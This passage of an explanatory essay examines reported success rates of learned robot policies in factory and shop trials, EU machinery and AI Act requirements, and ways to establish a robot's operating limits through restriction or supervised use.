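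Many of the figures in Epoch AI's review come from companies that have robots to sell, though Epoch AI itself does not. Dyna Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. It also reported folding over 200,000 towels for commercial clients, 99% of them acceptably. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that a robot can handle new objects or places unless a test has shown that it can.

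Siemens published a less flattering record in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company trained π0.5 to control two arms at its factory in Erlangen. The robot had to take a transparent bag, which held a manual and a cable, from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close. The team installed light panels, fixed the positions of the box and the bin, and recorded 2,535 demonstrations on site, about ten hours in total.

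The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. The percentages in the failure table are consistent with 13 failures in each of two trials with a pile of 30 bags, a success rate of just under 60%, but also with 26 failures per trial and a much lower success rate. Siemens's account of the failure is credible because the company sells factory automation and had reason to prefer a success.

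AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, reports a far better result from a tablet factory in Nanchang. During a six-day livestream in June, its robots worked for more than 64 hours and performed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%. Zhang (2026), in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, gives the same rate but applies it to the more than 17,000 tablets that the robots inspected. A 99.99% success rate means six or seven failures in 64,828 tasks, but only about two in 17,625 tablets, the line's total output. Zhang also describes a communication fault that caused two tablets to stack up and required a person to step in.

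The robots had already spent about six months on production lines at that factory, where engineers had found and fixed about 60 problems. The figure, measured by the robots' manufacturer, is therefore evidence of what a robot can achieve in one well-prepared setting.

The same company put six robots of the same model, the G2, in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and showed the shift in a livestream that it promoted in November. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* lists the 1,730 tasks that they completed:

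| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over items | 369 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings, which require no grasping, make up 39% of the total. The list also omits the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Four robots did adequately, but the shelf robot couldn't keep up with sales, and the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and did not come back.

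Qubit's *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), a Hungarian press report, calls the test mainly good advertising for the manufacturer and notes that there is no information about how many people supported the robots or what maintenance cost. Even so, the test shows that a success rate from one workplace is little help in predicting how robots will perform in another. An owner who had read only the factory result would be unlikely to have predicted that a full bin could lead a robot to go out of the door.

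### What the law and the standards require

In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, taking into account both its intended use and "any reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Council of the European Union, 2023). The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January (IBF Solutions), and will replace a 2006 directive.

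Misuse is foreseeable if it follows from ordinary human behaviour, and a robot that accepts any instruction can be misused in many foreseeable ways. People who have seen a robot handle one object tend to trust it with similar ones, so the maker of a can-shelving robot should expect owners to ask it to shelve glass jars. Prohibiting jars in the manual is a weak safeguard if the robot will try to lift one anyway.

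The rules for AI in machines are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission has to write them into the Machinery Regulation. They must apply from 2 August 2028, according to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

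These requirements include risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They should also result in something close to an envelope statement, because Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to state a system's tested level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

These duties may not apply to many robots. A machine counts as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. Its AI must be a safety component or be able to endanger people or property by failing, and the machine must belong to a category for which the law provides outside assessment. The UK government's memorandum, reproduced by the Department for the Economy, estimates that relatively few machines currently meet both. AI that only provides convenience or automation doesn't count. The policy that shelves the cans, which causes most of the surprises,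 is therefore not high-risk, though a vision system that stops the arm when it detects a person could be.

International standards provide more detail on safety, but they have the same gap. The main ones for robots are ISO 10218-1 for industrial robots (2025 edition) and ISO 13482 for personal care robots (2014). ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, covers robots that work alongside people. ISO was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, in 2025 for humanoids that have to keep their balance. Ando considers the existing standards a good foundation for mechanical safety, but argues that robots with learned policies also need a check on whether an instruction makes sense where the robot is working.

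### Restrict the robot or learn by using it?

A maker can shorten the statement of a robot's limits by restricting the conditions the robot works in. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the warehouse robots in Rivière and Denain's review, picks a wide variety of items, but it stays in one place, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle something. If the cameras, lights and shelves are fixed, the number of factors that vary may fall from a dozen to two or three, few enough for the maker to test every combination.

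Restricting a robot's working conditions is not always enough. In the Siemens trial, the robot's performance was disappointing even with fixtures and controlled lighting. Restriction also removes much of the reason for buying a learned policy, because conventional automation may work better for a robot that only does one job in one place. Homes are especially hard to restrict, because people buy new pans and move the furniture.

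The alternative is to find the robot's limits by letting it work under supervision. The 60 problems at the Nanchang factory included misread sensors that caused collisions and commands that got lost between machines. Probably no one could have listed them all beforehand. Li Long, who manages robotics at the factory's owner, told Zhang that he hoped every problem would appear during the livestream. Zhu and colleagues also recommend letting a person take over during tests. They had steered the robot into failures by hand to record how to recover, and those situations may not match the ones the policy gets into by itself.

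Supervision takes time, and it protects people only if the supervisor can react fast enough. Watching a machine that rarely fails is also tedious, so the supervisor's attention may drift. A robot that shelves ten cans a day needs a month to complete the 299 flawless attempts that would show a failure rate below 1%. If the maker updates the policy every two weeks, the owner has to start again before she has finished. She would need the option of keeping the old version, or regression tests good enough to show that her results still apply to the new one.

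The two approaches can also work together. The Siemens team began with few bags in the bin, in easy-to-grasp positions, and removed these restrictions in stages. Before each new round of data collection, the policy had to succeed in at least 70% of its test attempts. An owner could do the same with a stricter threshold, leaving the robot unsupervised in conditions where it has met the threshold and watching it in one new condition at a time. For the can-shelving robot, she might start with the tall cans and add them to the unsupervised list only after enough attempts to rule out a success rate she wouldn't accept.
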